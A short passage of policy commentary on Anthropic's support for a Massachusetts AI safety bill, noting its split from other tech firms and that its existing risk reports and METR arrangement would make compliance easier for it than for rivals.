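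Anthropic supports the Massachusetts plan and has called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan. This put it at odds with other large technology companies (The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*). Its support is evidence that a leading developer considers the duties workable. But Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has METR's staff in its offices, so the law would require less change from it than from a rival starting from nothing.
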